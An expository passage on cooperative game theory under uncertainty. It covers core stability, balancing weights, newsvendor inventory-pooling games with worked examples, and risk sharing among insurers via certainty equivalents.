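# Stability of the grand coalition in cooperative games with random payoffs

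## What makes a split stable, and what a random value changes

A cooperative game is a mathematical model of people who can earn more together than apart and who can sign binding agreements about how to divide the proceeds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the theory in the 1940s, and most work since then has assumed that everyone knows beforehand what each group would earn. But partners often have to agree on a division before they know the total. For example, heirs agree on their shares before the house sells, and shops agree to share stock before they know the season's demand. In such cases, is there a division that gives no subgroup a reason to leave and work on its own?

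In *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) survey the answers researchers have given since the 1970s and find a small literature of very different models. The models differ largely because "no subgroup would rather leave" can mean several things when payoffs are random, but only one when they are certain.

### Blocking and the core

Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of players. A coalition is any nonempty subset S of N, and N itself is the grand coalition. The worth v(S) is the amount that S can earn by itself. Players can transfer money freely, so the members of S can divide v(S) however they like. An allocation, or split, is a list of payments x_1, …, x_n that add up to v(N). Let x(S) be the sum of the payments to the members of S.

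A coalition blocks a split if it can give every one of its members something that member prefers. When payments are sure, blocking comes down to comparing two numbers. If x(S) < v(S), the members of S can walk out, earn v(S), pay each of themselves the old share and divide what remains equally, so that all of them gain. If x(S) ≥ v(S), no division of v(S) can make every one of them better off. The core is the set of splits that no coalition can block, and for sure payments it consists of the lists x with

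x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The core may be empty even when all the players together earn more than any smaller group. Suppose each of three players earns 0 alone, any pair earns b > 0, and all three together earn G. If b = 60 and G = 80, the trio earns 20 more than any pair, but every split of the 80 leaves some pair with less than the 60 it could earn by leaving. Under an equal split, each pair gets about 53. If players 1 and 2 instead take 30 each and leave 20 for player 3, then players 1 and 3 get 50 together, so they can leave and take 35 and 25. Player 2, who now has nothing, can offer player 3 a better deal, and so on without end.

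The reason is in the three conditions that the pairs impose:

x_1 + x_2 ≥ b, x_1 + x_3 ≥ b, x_2 + x_3 ≥ b.

Each player appears in two of the three pair conditions, so adding them up gives 2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) ≥ 3b. The shares sum to G, so a stable split requires G ≥ 1.5b, and G > b is not enough. Whenever G ≥ 1.5b, an equal split is stable because it gives each pair 2G/3 ≥ b. With b = 60, the trio has to earn at least 90. At exactly 90, the core contains a single split, 30 each. Above 90, it contains more than one. Any two players must get at least b between them, so the third can get at most G − b, and every split of G with shares between 0 and G − b is stable.

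### Balancing weights and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The same method of adding up conditions works in every game if the conditions are weighted correctly. Balancing weights assign each coalition S a number λ_S ≥ 0 such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. λ_S is commonly read as the share of their time that the members of S spend working as S, an interpretation that *Multicoalitional solutions* (Gonzalez and Grabisch, 2013) discusses at length. A coalition active for half the time earns half its worth. In the three-player game, each pair can have weight 1/2, so every player spends half their time with each of the other two, and the three pairs together earn 1.5b.

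The theorem that bears the names of Olga Bondareva, who proved it in the early 1960s, and Lloyd Shapley, who reached it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967), gives the exact condition. The core is nonempty if and only if

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balancing weights λ.

A game that meets this condition is called balanced, meaning that no way of dividing the players' time among coalitions yields more than the grand coalition does.

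In one direction, if x is in the core, then multiplying each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) by λ_S and adding gives v(N) = x(N) ≥ Σ λ_S v(S), because each payment x_i appears with total weight 1. The other direction uses the linear programme that minimises the total payment x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for all S. Its dual, the companion problem with one variable for each condition, maximises Σ λ_S v(S) over all balancing weights, and the two problems have the same optimal value. If that value does not exceed v(N), then some list x satisfies every condition with x(N) = v(N), so x is a core split.

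The proof also gives the smallest subsidy to the grand coalition that would make an empty core nonempty. Gonzalez and Grabisch point out that this subsidy is the maximum of Σ λ_S v(S) minus v(N), when that difference is positive. In the game with b = 60 and G = 80, it is 10.

Time is only a loose interpretation of the weights. Nobody can be in two pairs at once, so, as Gonzalez and Grabisch observe, three pairs that each work half a unit of time need one and a half units in total. In practice, the threat to the trio comes from one pair at a time, not from a rota of all three. The weights are just a way to show that the pairs' claims cannot all be met out of the same G.

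The weights need not be equal. *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2025) gives a four-player example in which the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} have weight 1/3 each and the trio {2,3,4} has weight 2/3. Suppose that each of those pairs earns 60, the trio earns 90, and single players earn nothing. Suppose also that any other smaller coalition earns no more than it could by splitting into these groups and single players. The four players can then earn at most 90 by dividing into separate groups. But the weighted sum is 60 + 60 = 120, so the grand coalition has to earn at least 120 for a stable split to exist. If it earns exactly 120, the stable split is 30 each.

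Sometimes a division into separate groups sets the threshold instead. For three players the theorem reduces to five inequalities, which Dehez and Pacini (2024) write out in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*. Four of them require v(N) to be at least the total value of each division into separate groups, and the fifth is v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3}) ≤ 2v(N). In their numerical example, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 40, 69 and 66. The fifth inequality requires only v(N) ≥ 87.5, but players 2 and 3 can earn 66 together while player 1 earns 25 alone, so the threshold is 91.

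The number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of players, but only those for minimal balanced collections need to be checked. A balanced collection is minimal if no balancing weights exist once any of its coalitions are removed. These collections depend on the number of players and not on the worths, so the same list works for every game of a given size. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues generated the lists for up to seven players. Before their work, even the number of minimal balanced collections was unknown for more than four players.

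### Convex games

There is one large class of games for which nobody needs to check any weights. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S ⊆ T and i is not in T.

*Cores of convex games* (1971) describes convex games as those in which the incentive to join a coalition rises as the coalition grows. They always have a nonempty core, and the proof constructs a point in it. The players enter a room in the order 1, 2, …, n, and each receives the amount by which his arrival raises the worth of those present. These payments add up to v(N). When a member of any coalition S enters, the members of S who came earlier are already in the room, possibly with other people. By convexity, he receives at least what he would have added to those earlier members of S alone. Summed over S, the payments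 are at least v(S), so S cannot block. Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, sets out this argument and also shows that the splits obtained from all possible orders are exactly the corners of the core. The average of these splits over all orders is the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what he adds. The Shapley value is therefore also stable in a convex game.

Convexity is a much stronger condition than stability requires. In the symmetric game, the third player adds G − b to a pair and the second adds b to a single player, so the game is convex when G ≥ 2b. With b = 60, the game is convex from G = 120 but has a core from G = 90. At G = 100, paying by order of arrival gives the players 0, 60 and 40. Players 1 and 3 then leave, because they receive 40 together but can get 60 as a pair. An equal split of the same 100 is stable. Dehez and Pacini treated all possible pair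 worths in a suitably scaled three-player game as equally likely. Among the games that have a core and in which merging separate groups never lowers their total worth, 30 per cent were convex and 64 per cent had a stable Shapley value.

### When the worth is random

Now let v(S) be a random variable. Suijs, Borm and colleagues (1995) remark in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs* that players face no new problem if they can wait for the outcome before forming coalitions and dividing the money, because they then play an ordinary game with known values. The difficulty arises when they must agree before they know the outcome.

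In this version of the three-player example, each pair earns 60 for certain, while the trio's value G is either 60 or 140 with equal probability. We call these the low state and the high state, where a state is one possible outcome of the uncertainty. If G were certain, it would have to be at least 90 for a stable split to exist. G is above 90 in the high state and below it in the low state, and its average, 100, is above 90. Which of these facts matters depends on four choices in setting up the model. The eight cases, which range from shops with a common stock to a joint investment, vary these choices.

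**What the members sign.** A split of a random total can take three forms. Under a fixed promise, the members agree on sums of money beforehand and adjust them afterwards if the total turns out differently, as in the first models of random worth. A linear sharing rule pays player i the amount d_i + r_i·X, where X is the random total, the fixed transfers d_i add up to zero, and the fractions r_i are nonnegative and add up to one. A state-contingent contract names a separate payment to each player in each state, subject only to the condition that the payments in a state do not exceed the total in that state. For the trio, the three might look like this:

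| Form of split | Low state (total 60) | High state (total 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed promise of 40, 30, 30 | 40 short | 40 left over |
| Linear rule with transfers 20, −10, −10 and fractions 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 32, 14, 14 | 48, 46, 46 |
| State-contingent contract | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 50, 20 |

No linear rule can reproduce the contract in the last row, because player 3 receives more when the total is smaller. A linear rule also pays the same in any two states with the same total, even if player 1 has a strong outside partner in one of them and none in the other. A contract can set different payments in such states, but somebody then has to establish which state occurred, not just the total.

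Suijs and colleagues considered a still wider definition, in which the members may divide X into any random payments that add up to X, but kept to transfers and fractions because the wider definition makes computation hard. A wider choice of splits gives the grand coalition more ways to satisfy everyone. It normally also gives smaller coalitions more ways to block, because a coalition that leaves has to divide its own random worth and can usually use the same kinds of split.

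**How the members compare random payments.** Everybody prefers 35 to 30, but members may disagree about whether a sure 35 is better than a gamble that pays 50 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. A member who goes by expected values turns the gamble down, because its expected value is 30. A member who goes by medians accepts it, because its median is 50. Cautious members may turn down gambles that are better on average than the sure payment. *Bayesian Coalitional Games* (Ieong and Shoham, 2008) gives an example of a player who would earn 3.1 on average alone and is offered a contract that pays exactly 3 in every state. The player values a random payment at its mean minus a fifth of its variance. Working alone is then worth about 2.6, so the player stays.

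This choice also decides whether the theory for sure payments still applies. That theory gives each coalition a single number v(S), which is enough because a unit of money is worth the same to whoever holds it. With random payments, money still moves freely within each state, but the benefit of a payment depends on who bears which risk. As Ieong and Shoham point out, utility is then not transferable even though money is. In general a coalition has a whole set of satisfaction levels that it can secure for its members, and one must go back to the definition of blocking, as most of the models that Grabisch and Lorenzini review do. Herbert Scarf proved that such a game has a core if it is balanced, meaning that for every balanced collection of coalitions, any list of satisfaction levels that each of these coalitions could secure for its own members is also within reach of all the players together.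 *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives a new proof. A game can fail this condition and still have a core, so it helps a good deal when members' attitudes to risk allow a return to a single number per coalition.

Stability also depends on whether players can leave once they know the payoff. In the example, suppose the low state has occurred and the three players have 60 to share. However they divide it, some pair gets at most 40, but that pair could earn 60 by itself. If the agreement is binding, the pair is unlucky but has to stay. If it isn't binding, or if no court can verify which state occurred, the pair leaves, and the third player should have foreseen this when signing.

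Ieong and Shoham distinguish three times when a coalition may weigh its options: before anything is known (ex ante), after each player has learned something privately (ex interim), and after the state is public (ex post). Under their definition, a contract fails ex post if some coalition would object in even one possible state. Grabisch and Lorenzini find this unnatural and would consider only the state that did occur, which reduces the problem to an ordinary game with sure payoffs. The stricter reading seems more useful to people still deciding whether to sign, since they cannot know which state will occur.

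**The members may not know the odds or agree on them.** Much of the reasoning above relied on the low and high states being equally likely. Suppose instead that player 1 thinks the high state has probability 0.8 and player 2 thinks 0.2. If they agree that player 2 pays player 1 10 in the high state and player 1 pays player 2 10 in the low state, each expects to gain 6, though the bet adds nothing to the total. Members may also have different information. Ieong and Shoham describe a carpenter, a painter and a stonemason who consider building houses together. Each knows his own skill but can only guess at the skill of the other two, so each has a different estimate of what the partnership will earn. If no probabilities are available, a split has to be stable in every state the members think possible, or at least in the worst one.

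## Shops that share one stock: judging shares by expected value

Stability is easiest to check when the members are risk-neutral (they compare random payments by expected value alone), agree on the probabilities and must keep to the contract whatever happens. Each random worth can then be replaced by its expected value, which leaves an ordinary game with sure worths. In one much-studied case, a group of shops that order their stock together, a stable contract always exists.

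### The expected game

Let v_ω(S) be the worth of coalition S in state ω, and let V(S) be the average of v_ω(S) over the states, weighted by their probabilities. The expected game is the ordinary game with the worths V(S). Under a contract that pays player i the amount c_i(ω) in state ω, let y_i be the expected value of that payment. Ieong and Shoham state that no coalition can block the contract if and only if

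y(S) ≥ V(S) for every coalition S.

They omit the proof, but it is short. Suppose that S can block. Then S has a contract of its own under which each member i expects more than y_i. The contract's total payments cannot exceed v_ω(S) in any state ω, so their expected value is at most V(S). Therefore y(S) < V(S).

Suppose that y(S) < V(S), and let δ be the difference divided by the number of members of S. The members choose one person to carry the risk. Everyone else gets a sure payment of y_i + δ, and the risk-bearer gets whatever remains of v_ω(S), so the payments add up to v_ω(S) in every state. The risk-bearer may do badly in some states, but on average he also gets δ more than before. Every member therefore gains in expected value, so S blocks.

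It follows that a stable contract exists exactly when the expected game has a core, an equivalence that Grabisch and Lorenzini also report. The expected payments of a stable contract are a core split of V. In the other direction, if y is a core split of V, the players can sign a contract that pays player i

y_i + (v_ω(N) − V(N))/n.

Each player then gets his core share plus an equal part of the difference between the actual and expected totals. This contract is a linear sharing rule, so risk-neutral players gain nothing from writing a separate payment for every state. They could still do so, since with n players and d states, a contract that pays out the whole total can vary in (n − 1)(d − 1) independent ways without changing anybody's expected payment.

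For the trio that earns 60 or 140, V(N) is 100, above the threshold of 90. The stable contracts are those that pay out the full total and give each player between 0 and 40 on average. Both the linear rule and the state-contingent contract in the table above qualify, with expected payments of (40, 30, 30) and (40, 35, 25) respectively. If the high state has probability π, the trio earns 60 + 80π on average, so a stable contract exists as long as π is at least 3/8.

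If the game has a core in every state, the expected game has one too, because the balancedness inequalities still hold after averaging. The converse is false, because the trio's expected game has a core even though its game in the low state has none.

### Ordering under uncertain demand

A newsvendor must buy papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and every customer who finds none left is a lost sale. Shops that must order fashion or running shoes from distant factories months before the season have the same problem.

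Let D be a shop's random demand, h the cost of each unit left over and p the cost of each unit it is short. If the shop orders q, its expected cost is

E[h(q − D)⁺ + p(D − q)⁺],

where z⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One more unit in the order adds h to the cost if demand is no higher than q and saves p if demand is higher. With continuous demand, the best order is therefore the one that covers demand with probability p/(p + h). If h = p, this is the median.

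Several shops can do better by pooling their stock, because one shop's leftovers can fill another's shortage. Chen and Zhang (2006), in *A Stochastic Programming Duality Approach to Inventory Centralization Games*, mention the machine tool builder Okuma America, whose 46 distributors in North and South America can find a missing item in one another's stock. In the simplest model, all shops have the same h and p, and goods move between them for free. Only the total demand D_S of a coalition then matters, and its cost is

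c(S) = min_q E[h(q − D_S)⁺ + p(D_S − q)⁺].

This is the newsvendor game. Since c(S) is a cost, the inequalities reverse. A split is now a list of charges x_i with x(N) = c(N), and it is stable if x(S) ≤ c(S) for every S. The core is nonempty if and only if Σ λ_S c(S) ≥ c(N) for all balancing weights λ_S.

The game with profits is equivalent to the game with costs. *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions* (Doan and Nguyen, 2014) considers retailers who buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Such a retailer's profit equals its margin on all of its demand, minus a newsvendor cost in which h is the buying price and p is the margin. The margin on demand is the same whether the retailer works alone or in a group, so the retailers only need to negotiate over the newsvendor cost.

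Suppose each shop's demand is independently 0 or 10 units with equal probability, and h = p = 1. A shop on its own has an expected cost of 5 whatever it orders between 0 and 10. Two shops together can order 10, which matches their total demand half the time and misses it by 10 otherwise, so their combined expected cost is also 5. Three shops together have an expected cost of 7.5, half of what they would expect to pay separately.

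The three-shop cost also shows why the shortcut through convex games is not available here. For costs, the counterpart of convexity is that a shop adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. This fails because the first shop adds 5, the second adds nothing and the third adds 2.5. If each shop paid what it added, shops 1 and 3 would pay 7.5 together, although they could order as a pair for 5. The only stable division charges each shop 2.5, because the total is 7.5 and no pair may pay more than 5, so each shop must pay at least 2.5.

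### From normal demand to every demand

Hartman, Dror and Shaked (2000), in *Cores of Inventory Centralization Games*, proved that the core is nonempty when demands have symmetric distributions and when they are jointly normal. The normal case has a direct proof. A normal total is its mean plus its standard deviation σ_S times a standard normal variable. The shops can order the mean for certain, so only the fluctuation costs them anything, and c(S) = Kσ_S, where K depends on h and p alone. Now charge each shop

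x_i = K · Cov(D_i, D_N)/σ_N.

The charges add up to Kσ_N, the cost of the grand coalition. A coalition S pays K · Cov(D_S, D_N)/σ_N. A covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations, so this charge is at most Kσ_S, the cost S would pay alone.

For example, let h = p = 1, which makes K about 0.80. Suppose two independent shops have standard deviations of 3 and 4, so their total has a standard deviation of 5. Alone they would pay 2.39 and 3.19, and together they pay 3.99. Under the formula, they pay 1.44 and 2.55.

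Scarsini, Müller and Shaked (2002) resolved the open question of whether the core could be empty for less regular demand. In *The newsvendor game has a non-empty core*, they proved that it is never empty, whatever the joint distribution of the demands. Slikker and colleagues had independently reached the same result in 2001, according to *Cooperation between Multiple Newsvendors with Warehouses* (Özen, Fransoo and colleagues, 2004).

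The general result follows from two properties of L(D), the lowest expected cost of serving a random demand D. In this notation, c(S) = L(D_S).

First, merging two demands never raises the total cost: L(D + D′) ≤ L(D) + L(D′). If q is the best order for D and q′ is the best for D′, the shops can order q + q′ together. Any leftovers from one demand can then cover shortages in the other, so in every state the merged cost is at most the sum of the separate costs. The best merged order costs no more than q + q′.

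Second, the cost scales with demand. Multiplying demand and the order by any t ≥ 0 multiplies every leftover and every shortage by t, so L(tD) = tL(D).

Now take any balancing weights λ. The weights of the coalitions containing shop i sum to 1, so adding up λ_S D_S over all coalitions counts each D_i exactly once and gives D_N. Therefore

c(N) = L(Σ λ_S D_S) ≤ Σ L(λ_S D_S) = Σ λ_S L(D_S) = Σ λ_S c(S),

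and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem provides a core. The proof needs nothing from the demands except finite expected values.

The balancing weights can be read here as fractions of a shop's demand, a more literal meaning than shares of working time. For each coalition S it belongs to, a shop can assign the fraction λ_S of its demand to a stock shared with the other members of S. Pooling all these partial stocks gives the grand coalition's stock, and pooling never raises the cost.

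### A charge that no coalition can beat

The theorem says that stable charges exist but not what they are. With continuous demand, a simple formula gives one. Let q be the grand coalition's best order, and let ζ be a price per unit of demand that depends on the state: ζ = p if total demand exceeds q, and ζ = −h otherwise. Charge shop i

x_i = E[ζD_i].

The price is what one more unit of demand would cost the group. In a shortage, an extra customer means one more lost sale, which costs p. When stock is left over, an extra customer takes a unit that would otherwise have cost h, so the shop that brings in that customer receives h.

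To check that the charges are stable, note that ζ is zero on average, since the best order covers demand with probability p/(p + h). Subtracting any fixed number from demand therefore leaves the charge unchanged. For the grand coalition, x(N) = E[ζ(D_N − q)], which is p times the shortage or h times the leftover, averaged over the states. That is c(N). For a coalition S with any order r of its own,

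x(S) = E[ζ(D_S − r)] ≤ E[p(D_S − r)⁺ + h(r − D_S)⁺],

because ζ is never above p and never below −h. The inequality holds for the best r as well, so x(S) ≤ c(S).

Chen and Zhang derived these charges by linear programming duality, the method behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. In their interpretation, an outside firm offers to take over the ordering and bills each unit of demand at a price that depends on the state, and the optimal prices are ζ. If total demand has a positive probability of equalling the order exactly, the price in that event is an intermediate value that keeps the average at zero. They note that for continuous demand, the charges are the same as those Montrucchio and Scarsini (2005) had constructed by a different method in *Large Newsvendor Games*.

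Since ζ averages zero, E[ζD_i] is the covariance between the price and the shop's demand. A shop pays for having high demand in seasons when the shared stock runs short, regardless of its average demand. If demands are independent, no shop's charge is negative, because higher demand at one shop can only make a shortage more likely.

Stable charges can still split the saving unevenly. In one of Chen and Zhang's examples, two retailers also pay 5 for each unit they order, with p = 10 and h = 2. Their demands are (2, 1), (1, 3) or (5, 5), with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their expected costs are 16 and 20.2 alone and 32.6 together, a saving of 3.6. Under the duality method they pay 12.4 and 20.2, so the first retailer gets the whole saving. Every other division of the 3.6 that leaves neither retailer worse off is also stable.

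Chen and Zhang prove that the core is also nonempty with quantity discounts, whenever the cost of each extra unit falls as the order grows. In their example, three retailers pay 3 per unit for the first six units and 2 per unit after that. Together they pay 34.4, and their shares under the method are 10, 14.2 and 10.2. Any retailer or pair of retailers that left the group would pay exactly 2 more in total.

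### Three shops with opposite demand

Correlation can turn a charge into a payment. Let h = p = 1, and let shops 1 and 3 always sell the same amount, 0 or 10 with equal probability. Shop 2 sells 10 when they sell 0, and 0 when they sell 10. The costs are then:

| Coalition | Total demand | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any single shop | 0 or 10 | 5 |
| {1,2} or {2,3} | always 10 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 0 or 20 | 10 |
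| {1,2,3} | 10 or 20 | 5 |

The charges must add up to 5. Shops 1 and 2 can order exactly 10 together and have no cost, so x_1 + x_2 ≤ 0, which leaves shop 3 with at least 5. Shop 3 can keep its cost to 5 on its own, so it pays at most 5, and therefore exactly 5. The same argument with shops 2 and 3 gives x_1 = 5, so x_2 = −5. The only stable charges are (5, −5, 5).

The formula gives the same answer. If the group orders 15, ζ is 1 when shops 1 and 3 sell 10 each and −1 when shop 2 sells 10. Shops 1 and 3 therefore pay 5 on average, and shop 2 receives 5.

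Without pooling, the three shops would pay 15 in total, so pooling saves 10, all of which goes to shop 2. Only shop 2's demand offsets that of shops 1 and 3, so each of them can outbid the other for it until neither pays less than it would alone. If shop 3 did not exist, shops 1 and 2 could agree on any charges from (5, −5) to (−5, 5). If a fourth shop joined whose demand always matched shop 2's, all four could order 20 and pay nothing in total. Shops 1 and 3 would then each pay the same amount t, the other two would each receive t, and any t between −5 and 5 would be stable.

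These charges are averages, and the shops still have to decide who pays what in each state. If they order 15, they are always 5 units over or 5 short, so the cost is always 5 and the payments can be fixed. If they order 10, the expected cost is the same, but the actual cost is 0 in one state and 10 in the other. They could agree that nobody pays in the first state and that shops 1 and 3 each pay 10 in the second, with 10 going to shop 2 and 10 covering the cost. Risk-neutral shops are indifferent between the two plans, but cautious ones would not be.

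Shop 2 also could not see its advantage in its own books. Each of the three shops has a demand of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so only the joint record shows which of them offsets the others. The stable charges depend on the joint distribution, but Doan and Nguyen point out that retailers usually collect their sales figures separately before they join forces, so they may know each shop's demand distribution quite well and the joint one hardly at all.

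### Many shops

Scarsini and colleagues give conditions under which the core is a single point, as it is for the three shops above. Montrucchio and Scarsini show that the core also contains just one split when there is a continuum of shops, each accounting for a negligible part of demand. They also show that, for a particular class of demands, the core shrinks to a point as the number of shops grows.

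The two shops with normal demand show how this happens. With one shop of each kind, the shop with standard deviation 3 can pay anything from 0.80 to 2.39. Now suppose there are ten copies of each shop, and copies of the same shop always sell equal amounts. One shop of each kind could leave as a pair and pay 3.99, so no such pair will accept paying more. The whole group pays ten times that amount, so every such pair must pay exactly 3.99, and all copies of a shop must pay the same. Each shop must also pay at least what it adds to the cost of the other nineteen, since otherwise they would do better without it. Each shop with standard deviation 3 must therefore pay between 1.39 and 1.49, close to the 1.44 that the formula gives. This range keeps narrowing as the number of copies grows.

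### Checking a proposed split

Shops that use the formula can find a stable split without examining any coalition. If an accountant proposes different charges, perhaps because the formula's charges look unfair, any of more than a billion coalitions might object when there are 30 shops. Chen and Zhang prove that checking whether a given proposal is stable is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

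The proof turns a known hard problem, Subset Sum, into a question about shops. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive and negative whole numbers add up to zero. With two equally likely states and h = p = 2, the cost of a coalition equals the difference between its total demands in the two states. Each number a_j becomes a shop whose demand is 2a_j higher in the first state than in the second, and one last shop brings the difference for the whole group to 1. The proposal is to charge each shop an equal share of that 1.

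For the numbers 3, −5 and 2, the differences are 6, −10 and 4, and the last shop's is 1. Each shop pays 1/4. The three numbers add up to zero, so the first three shops have the same total demand in both states and could have no cost on their own. Under the proposal they pay 3/4 in total, so they leave. If the numbers are 3, −5 and 4, no selection adds up to zero. Every coalition would then have a cost of at least 1 by itself, so nobody objects. In general, the equal split is stable exactly when no selection from the list adds up to zero.

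This argument shows that no efficient test can cover every case unless P = NP. But Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers are large, so a quick test may still exist for shops whose demands are small whole numbers.

### Unequal costs and actual demand

The existence proof relied on all shops having the same h and p. *Allocation of gains from inventory centralization in newsvendor environments* (Hartman and Dror, 2005) found that when these costs differ, the expected game can have an empty core, and a joint stock may not even save money. Suppose two shops always sell the same amount as each other, either 0 or 10 with equal probability. One has h = p = 1 and the other h = p = 3, and a joint warehouse would bear the higher costs on every unit. On average, the shops would pay 5 and 15 separately but 30 together.

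The problem in this example comes from imposing one shop's costs on the other. In the models of Chen and Zhang and of Özen and colleagues, each shop keeps its own prices or costs, and the group pays to redirect goods from the warehouses once it knows the demand. The shops can always keep ordering and selling as they did alone, and the core is never empty. A fixed charge for using a warehouse can change this. Chen and Zhang note that, even with known demand, the game can then become one of choosing which facilities to open, and the core of such a game may be empty.

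Once the season is over, the shops can instead compare the actual bill with what each group would have paid had it ordered for itself. Hartman and Dror showed that this game of realised costs can have an empty core even if all shops have the same h and p.

This can happen with three shops whose demands are independent and normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Let each leftover unit cost h = 1 and each unit short cost p = 9, so that the best order covers demand nine times in ten. A single shop then orders about 126, a pair 236 and the trio 344. Suppose demand at each shop turns out to be 118. A pair would have had almost exactly the right stock and paid about 0.25. The trio is nearly 10 units short and pays about 86. However the shops divide this cost, some pair pays at least 57. Even three shops ordering separately would have paid only about 23 in total.

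Pooling saves money because a larger group needs less spare stock per shop, about 15 units for all three shops together, 18 for a pair and 26 for a single shop. When all three sell somewhat more than usual, the trio's smaller reserve runs out before the reserves of a pair or a single shop would. The expected costs already include such seasons, so they don't make the agreement a mistake. Chen and Zhang suggest that each shop pay a fixed fraction of the actual bill, equal to its share of the expected cost in a core split. This is stable for risk-neutral shops that sign in advance, even though no division of the bill can satisfy everyone in hindsight.

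Dror, Guardiola and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Realization Games in Newsvendor Inventory Centralization*, doubt that expected savings alone will persuade shops that look at their results every season. A coalition's average realised cost approaches c(S) over many seasons, so they adapt Lehrer's rule for repeatedly dividing the same budget. In each round, the rule gives the whole budget to one player, chosen to make up for coalitions that have so far received too little. They prove that the resulting charges converge to the core of the expected game with probability 1.

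This works only if the shops average their costs rather than their demands. Dror and colleagues define their running game by putting average demand into the cost formula, which removes the fluctuations that cause the cost. For example, a shop that orders 5 units and faces a demand of 0 or 10 has a cost of 5 every season. Its average demand tends to 5, and the formula gives a cost of zero for that demand.

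## Insurers who pool their risks: certainty equivalents for cautious members

When members care about risk, a contract's expected value no longer determines what it is worth to them. A member is risk-averse if he prefers receiving the expected value of any gamble for certain to taking the gamble. Member i's certainty equivalent for a random payment X, written m_i(X), is the sure amount he finds as good as X. If X is a coin toss that pays 0 or 100, and he finds it as good as a sure 40, then m_i(X) = 40, and he would accept up to 10 less than the expected value of 50 to avoid the risk.

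With cautious members, a coalition's worth can still be a single number if certainty equivalents satisfy one condition:

m_i(X + d) = m_i(X) + d for every random payment X and every sure amount d.

A sure extra 10 then raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 10, however risky the rest of the payment is. The condition holds for members who subtract a fixed multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the mean. It also holds for members who judge by a quantile, although they need not be cautious. It fails for a member who maximises the expected square root of her payment. She values a fair coin toss for 0 or 100 at 25, because √25 is the average of √0 and √100. If she also receives a sure 100, she faces a toss for 100 or 200, which she values at about 146. The sure 100 raises her certainty equivalent by about 121 because she minds the same risk less when she is richer.

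### From the random game to an ordinary one

For each coalition S, let v(S) be the largest total of certainty equivalents that its members can reach:

v(S) = max Σ m_i(Y_i),

where the sum runs over the members of S and the Y_i are any permitted split of the coalition's random worth. The permitted splits may be linear sharing rules only, or all state-contingent contracts. All that matters is that the members can add sure transfers that sum to zero. In 1996, Suijs and colleagues proved that the random game then has a core exactly when the ordinary game v has one, and the theorem also belongs to Suijs and Borm (1999), *Stochastic cooperative games*.

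The proof follows the one for the expected game, with certainty equivalents in place of expected values. Let y_i be player i's certainty equivalent under some split of the grand coalition's payoff. If a coalition S can block this split, then v(S) > y(S), as before.

Now suppose that y(S) < v(S). The members of S start from the split that attains v(S), which gives each member i a certainty equivalent z_i. Each member then receives a transfer of y_i − z_i + δ, where δ is v(S) − y(S) divided by the number of members. The transfers sum to zero, and by the condition each one changes the recipient's certainty equivalent by exactly the amount transferred. Each member ends with a certainty equivalent of y_i + δ, so S blocks.

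A split is therefore stable exactly when its certainty equivalents y satisfy y(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. Since y(N) cannot exceed v(N), the certainty equivalents of a stable split form a core split of v. Conversely, if y is a core split of v, the players can start from the split that attains v(N) and use transfers to bring their certainty equivalents to y.

For risk-neutral members, m_i is the expected value and v is the expected game. The theorem implies that cautious members can negotiate how to divide the risk, which determines v(N), separately from the payments between them, which determine whether anyone leaves.

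### Sharing claims in proportion to risk tolerance

Insurers pass parts of their risks to one another through reinsurance. The usual model gives insurer i the exponential utility function −exp(−t/τ_i), where t is money and τ_i is the insurer's risk tolerance. The certainty equivalent is then

m_i(X) = −τ_i log E[exp(−X/τ_i)].

Adding a sure d to X multiplies the expectation by exp(−d/τ_i) and so adds d to m_i. An even chance of winning or losing 10 is as bad as a sure loss of 4.3 for an insurer with a tolerance of 10, but only as bad as a sure loss of 0.5 for one with a tolerance of 100. If X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent is μ − σ²/(2τ_i).

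Let X_i be insurer i's income minus its claims and τ_i its risk tolerance, and let X_S and τ_S be the totals for a coalition S. The members' total certainty equivalent depends on how they divide X_S. Suppose two insurers with tolerances of 1 and 3 share a normal result with mean 0 and variance 8, so that a fraction r of it has variance 8r². With equal shares, the risk lowers their certainty equivalents by 1 and 0.33, or 1.33 in total. If the more tolerant insurer takes three quarters, the reductions are 0.25 and 0.75, or 1 in total. The reduction would also be 1 for a single insurer with a tolerance of 4 that bore the whole risk.

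In general, the best division gives each member the fraction τ_i/τ_S, and

v(S) = −τ_S log E[exp(−X_S/τ_S)].

The proof uses Hölder's inequality. If positive weights p_i sum to 1, the expected value of a product of positive variables A_i^{p_i} is at most the product of the terms (E[A_i])^{p_i}. Let the Y_i be any split of X_S, and take A_i = exp(−Y_i/τ_i) and p_i = τ_i/τ_S. The product of the A_i^{p_i} is exp(−X_S/τ_S). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ_S gives

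Σ m_i(Y_i) ≤ −τ_S log E[exp(−X_S/τ_S)],

with equality when every member takes the fraction τ_i/τ_S. So even a contract with a separate payment in every state cannot beat fixed fractions. As Baton and Lemaire (1981), in *The Core of a Reinsurance Market*, point out, the fractions depend on the tolerances alone, which leaves the companies to bargain only over side payments.

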